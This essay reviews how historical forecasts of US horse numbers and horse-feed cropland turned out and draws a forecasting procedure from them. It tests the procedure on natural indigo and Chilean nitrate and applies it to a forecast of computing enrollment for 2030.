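Officials worried about a horse shortage almost as soon as tractors began to sell. According to the chapter that Miller reprints, H. C. Taylor, who ran USDA's farm management office, feared in 1920 that farmers might switch to tractors too quickly and leave the country without enough draft animals. The Waipa Post (1926), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that many experts expected a horse shortage within four or five years.

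USDA's forecasters were more careful. *The Agricultural Outlook for 1926* (1926) said that farmers had plenty of work animals for the coming year but would eventually face an "acute shortage" if breeding kept falling. It said the timing depended on how many farmers switched to mechanical power.

The argument that horses would run short rested on the number of colts needed to replace losses, about 67 a year for every 1,000 animals. *The Horse Situation*, published in Minnesota Farm Management Service Notes in April 1926, used this figure when farms reporting to USDA were raising only about 44. At that rate the number of horses would fall, but there would be a shortage only if farmers wanted more horses than they had.

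The table compares forecasts of the number of horses and mules with the 14.5 million on farms in 1940. Cavert quotes the 1929 forecast.

| Forecast | Number expected | Compared with 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| USDA, 1926, if breeding did not recover and horses lived 15 years | About half the 1926 number, or 10.8 million | 26% too low |
| USDA, 1929, if breeding did not recover | 11 million within ten years | 24% too low |
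| Cavert, 1930, from colts born in 1923 and 1924 | 12.1 million | 17% too low |
| Government economists, 1931, at current birth rates | 10 million by 1940 | 31% too low |
| Government economists, 1931, with as much breeding as possible | Less than 15 million by 1940 | Correct |

All these forecasters were right that the number would fall a long way. The first four figures were too low partly because the forecasters who made them assumed breeding would not recover. *Work Horses Scarce, Prices Are Higher* reports that the number of colts stopped falling in 1932 and rose in the next two years. Horses also lasted longer once trucks and tractors had taken over the heaviest work.

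John Williams, who was in charge of USDA's work on horses and mules, made a much worse forecast. In *Farmers Need More Horses*, he warned that their number would fall by 30 to 40 per cent in five years unless farmers resumed breeding. The article has no year, but he counted a fall of 17 per cent since 1920, which dates it to about 1927. Farms then had 21 million horses and mules. Eight years later they still had about 16.7 million, according to *The Southern Planter* (1936), a fall of only a fifth.

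The usual arithmetic of births and deaths would have given Williams a better answer. With 67 deaths and about 34 births a year for every 1,000 animals, the number of animals falls by 3.3 per cent a year, or roughly 16 per cent in five years. Williams may have thought that many old horses were about to die at around the same time.

Farmers managed with fewer horses for three reasons:

- They had more working animals than they needed. In Minnesota there were 38 grown horses and mules for every 1,000 acres of improved land in 1925, compared with 35 in 1910.
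- Each horse could do more work. The Illinois farms that Handschin and colleagues studied used each horse for about 930 hours a year, or roughly three hours per working day.
- When horses became scarcer and more expensive, farmers had more reason to buy tractors.

In *Stock Farmers Advised to Raise Colts*, H. C. M. Case of the University of Illinois correctly said that within five years farmers would have to use more tractors or start raising more colts, and they used more tractors. Case still expected a shortage of horses and higher prices. He was partly right, since work horses became scarcer and more expensive for a while in the mid-1930s.

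Following the warnings could be expensive. In December 1936 *The Southern Planter* published figures from the Horse Association, by then called the Horse and Mule Association of America. The association held that about 15 per cent of animals should be under two years old, but the figure for horse colts in Delaware was 6.2 per cent. A farmer who bred a mare in 1937 because of this would have had a horse ready for work in about 1941. But *The Farm Outlook for 1939*, from USDA's Bureau of Agricultural Economics, reported that prices had dropped and would probably be worse for colts sold two or three years later.

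### The horse's return in 1932

In May 1932 Wayne Dinsmore of the Horse Association announced that horses were once again the main source of power on Midwestern farms. Time reports that he had toured Illinois and Iowa and found 18 horses working in the fields for every tractor. The Manawatu Times' *The Horse Comes Back* (1932) adds that at least half the tractors were idle because feed was cheap and tractor fuel was expensive.

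Dinsmore was probably right that farmers were using their horses more, but a count of horses exaggerates how much of the work they did. If each tractor pulled as much as ten horses, tractors supplied 10 ÷ 28, or about 36 per cent, of the pulling power he saw. Farmers also still had the idle tractors and could use them again when crop prices recovered.

Tractor sales alone would also have misled a forecaster in 1932, since the number of tractors hardly changed for two years. Farmers could afford little of anything, so they were not investing in horses either, and the number of colts had only just stopped falling. A forecaster therefore needs to look at investment in both the old and the new technology over more than one or two bad years.

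### What farmers planned and what Cavert expected

Farmers also underestimated how many horses they would give up. In Cavert's 1929 survey, farmers with tractors expected to need 16 per cent fewer horses in 1934, while those without tractors planned almost no change. Allowing for the small share of Minnesota farms that had tractors, Cavert estimated that the state's farmers would need about 5 per cent fewer horses overall. Nationally, the number of horses and mules fell by 14 per cent between the start of 1929 and the start of 1935.

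The comparison is rough because it sets one state's plans against a national count. Still, the answers show a common problem with such surveys, which is that each farmer probably assumed horse prices and tractors would stay much as they were. Few of those without a tractor expected to rely on one, and only 7 of 293 planned to do all their heavier work by tractor within five years.

Cavert predicted that farmers would use fewer horses than they planned, because horse prices would rise and tractors would improve. He was right that they would use fewer, although the Depression delayed the rise in horse prices.

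Cavert also made the most useful forecast for growers of oats and hay. He expected the loss of feed demand to continue for several years, because farmers had raised so few colts in the 1920s that a further large fall in the number of horses was already certain. This meant he did not have to guess how many tractors farmers would buy. The decline in horses and mules freed another 22 million acres in the 1930s.

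### A forecasting procedure

These successes and errors suggest six questions for anyone forecasting what will happen to a supplier:

1. How much of its sales depends on the work that machines are replacing? A quoted percentage may refer to only part of the market. The chapter reprinted by Miller gives an estimate that draft animals ate 68 per cent of the country's oats. Cavert's figure for farm animals was only 44 per cent, because he did not apply the 68 per cent to oats that farmers sold or kept for seed.
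2. How fast is the change? Purchases of new machines, births of colts and hiring of beginners change before the total number of machines, horses or workers does. It also helps to ask which remaining jobs engineers are trying to automate.
3. What else can the supplier do with its land, buildings or skills? An oat field could grow corn, but a stallion had few other uses.
4. How will prices respond in the market that receives the diverted output? If buyers want little more at a lower price, the supplier's problem spreads to other producers.
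5. How much do the producers owe? Debt can turn a small loss of income into a foreclosure.
6. How quickly can producers leave? Breeders could stop raising colts within a year, but farm families could not easily leave the land during the Depression.

Forecasters can estimate the supplier's own loss from the answers on dependence, speed and other uses. The answers on elasticity, debt and the ease of leaving help them judge whether other people will suffer too.

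A forecaster should also predict the supply of horses, workers or machines separately from the demand for them. The horse experts often confused the two. A fall in supply causes a shortage only if demand does not fall as fast.

### Testing the procedure on 1920

Someone trying to forecast 1930 feed cropland in the early 1920s could have started with the census of January 1920, which, as printed by USDA, counted 25.2 million horses and mules on farms. There were 1.72 million colts between one and two years old but only 1.59 million under one, which suggests that births had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year.

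If animals live fifteen years and their ages are evenly spread, a third of those alive in 1920, or 8.4 million, will still be alive in 1930. Adding ten years of births gives the total:

animals in 1930 = 8.4 million + colts born in 1920–29

The forecast depends mostly on births. If they keep falling by 8 per cent a year, farmers raise 10.3 million colts over the decade and have 18.7 million animals in 1930. If births stay at the 1919 level, farmers have 24.3 million animals in 1930. In a severe case, births halve at once and farmers have 16.3 million. The severe case was possible, since the birth rate had fallen from 115 colts per 1,000 animals in 1890 to 72 in 1900 without competition from tractors.

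City horses need a separate estimate. The number of city horses and mules fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.08 million in 1920. If it falls by the same percentage in the next decade, the land needed to feed them will shrink from 10 million acres to 6 million, or to about 3 million if the same number of animals disappears.

The table assumes that farm animals needed 80 million acres in 1920 and that this area shrinks in line with their number.

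| Births of colts in the 1920s | Farm animals in 1930 (millions) | Land for farm animals (million acres) | Land for city animals (million acres) | Total (million acres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the 1919 level | 24.3 | 77 | 6 | 83 |
| Fall 8 per cent a year | 18.7 | 59 | 5 | 64 |
| Halve at once | 16.3 | 52 | 3 | 55 |
| Actual | 18.6 | 63 | 2 | 65 |

A reasonable forecast would have been 64 million acres, with perhaps an 80 per cent chance that the figure would fall between 55 and 83 million. Farmers raised only about 731,000 colts a year in 1923 and 1924, a third fewer than this forecast implies, but horses lived longer than it assumes, so the two errors largely canceled out.

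The test is also easier than a real forecast. The starting figure of 90 million acres comes from a series that USDA calculated later, so a forecaster at the time would have had to estimate it. Anyone who designs a test today knows what happened and can choose assumptions that work. A forecast from only two years of births would have been fragile, so the range has to be wide.

Even so, counting colts does much better than two obvious alternatives. The number of horses and mules on farms rose by about 5 per cent between 1910 and 1920. Extending that trend, while letting city horses decline, gives about 90 million acres in 1930, which is no fall at all. Counting tractors would not have helped much either, because if each tractor replaced 2.4 horses, the 246,000 tractors of 1920 had displaced about 590,000 animals, only 2 per cent of the total.

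### Would the procedure work for indigo and nitrate?

A forecasting method built from one case may fit only that case. Natural indigo and Chilean nitrate are useful comparisons because factory-made substitutes replaced both within a few decades.

Indigo is a blue dye that growers, mostly in India, extracted from plants. The German chemical company BASF began selling a synthetic version in 1897. World output of natural indigo fell from about 19,000 tons that year to about 1,000 tons in 1914. The First World War then cut off German dye, and Indian growers briefly recovered part of their market.

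Much of the land could grow food crops or sugar, but the move away from indigo still hurt many tenants. In the Champaran district of Bihar, British planters had required tenants to grow indigo on part of their land. When indigo became unprofitable, planters made many tenants accept higher rents or pay cash to be released from this duty. Mohandas Gandhi took up their cause in 1917.

Chile mined nitrate in the Atacama Desert and sold it for fertilizer and explosives. In 1913, BASF opened the first large factory for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air. Ammonia could replace nitrate in both uses, but Chile's sales did not collapse at once, because the First World War raised demand for explosives and farmers later bought more fertilizer. Chile still produced about 2.5 million tons of nitrate in 1925, with some 60,000 workers. By 1934 it produced about 800,000 tons with 14,000 workers. The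 Depression caused part of that fall, but the industry never regained its former place in the world market.

| | Horse feed | Natural indigo | Chilean nitrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Cropland fell 30% in 15 years | Output fell about 95% in 17 years | Output held up for years, then fell by two-thirds in nine |
| Other uses | Food and feed for other animals | Food crops and sugar | Very few in the desert |
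| Who suffered | Farmers in general, through lower prices | Planters, and tenants who paid to stop growing indigo | Miners, desert towns and the Chilean government |

The nitrate case most clearly supports watching new investment. Chile's nitrate sales looked healthy in 1925, but companies abroad were building ammonia plants that would later take its customers. Demand for natural indigo fell faster than demand for horse feed, partly because dyers could switch to the synthetic product with their next order, while farmers kept feeding the horses they already owned for years.

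The three cases also show that when land has other uses, the loss is spread among more producers. Oat growers could plant other crops, which put downward pressure on the prices other farmers received. Nitrate miners had no other product to sell, so most of the harm stayed in Chile.

These comparisons are inexact because synthetic dye and ammonia competed directly with the supplier's own product, while oats lost their market when people stopped using horses. All three are also famous collapses, so they cannot show how often a threatened supplier survives. Railways, for example, increased the work for English horses for decades, though a forecaster in 1830 could easily have predicted a decline.

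### A forecast for computing courses

Computing enrollment is a present-day example, since students, like horse breeders, commit years ahead. The forecast here is of how many students will be in four-year computing programs in the United States in fall 2030. Enrollment fell from about 232,500 in 2024 to 206,400 in 2025 and an estimated 181,000 in 2026.

These totals include students who enrolled before the decline began, so the size of each new class is a better guide to speed. The central forecast makes five assumptions:

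- The fall of 12.4 per cent in the latest preliminary figures applies to all four-year programs.
- The four classes enrolled in 2024 were the same size, about 58,000 students each.
- Students take four years to graduate.
- The whole decline came from smaller new classes, not from older students changing subject.
- New classes stay at their current size until 2030.

On these assumptions, about 32,000 students entered in both 2025 and 2026. Total enrollment would keep falling as the larger classes graduated, until it reached about 130,000 in 2028, and would be about the same in 2030.

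The assumption about older students is the weakest. If half the decline came from students leaving computing partway through, new classes shrank only to about 45,000, and total enrollment could settle much closer to its present level.

The probabilities in the table are judgments, not results of a model. They allow for the recovery of computing enrollment after the dot-com bust, and for the chance that AI will match the best human programmers before 2030.

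| Enrollment in fall 2030 | Average new class, 2027–30 | Probability | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 90,000 | Under 22,500 | 20% | AI does most of the work that beginners used to do |
| 90,000–150,000 | 22,500–37,500 | 45% | Employers still hire beginners, but far fewer than before |
| 150,000–200,000 | 37,500–50,000 | 25% | Hiring partly recovers |
| Over 200,000 | Over 50,000 | 10% | New kinds of computing work, or a shortage of graduates, bring students back |

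There is about an 80 per cent chance that enrollment in 2030 will be between 70,000 and 200,000, and about the same chance that it will be below the 2026 level.

A fall to 130,000 would leave computing departments with 28 per cent fewer students than now. Colleges would lose much less if those students chose other subjects. If three-quarters of them enrolled in something else at the same college and paid the same fees, the college would lose about 7 per cent of its current fee income from computing students (0.28 × 0.25). Specialized colleges and those that borrowed to build for the boom are most at risk. This decline would be too small to cause a general slump in higher education, since about 50,000 students would be spread across much larger subjects.

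Several observations should change these probabilities:

- The number of new students in fall 2027 matters most. If the new class is at least 20 per cent smaller than in 2026, the chance of fewer than 90,000 students should rise to about 40 per cent. If it is at least 10 per cent larger, the chance of more than 150,000 should rise from 35 to about 60 per cent.
- If the employment gap between young workers in jobs exposed to AI and those in other jobs narrowed for a year while AI kept improving, enrollment would be more likely to recover.
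- More advertisements for beginners would be a better sign than more advertisements for software engineers in general.
- If AI could complete long, open-ended software projects without an experienced engineer checking the work, even a recovery in hiring might not last.
- If easier visas brought back foreign students, enrollment could rise without any improvement in the jobs available to graduates.
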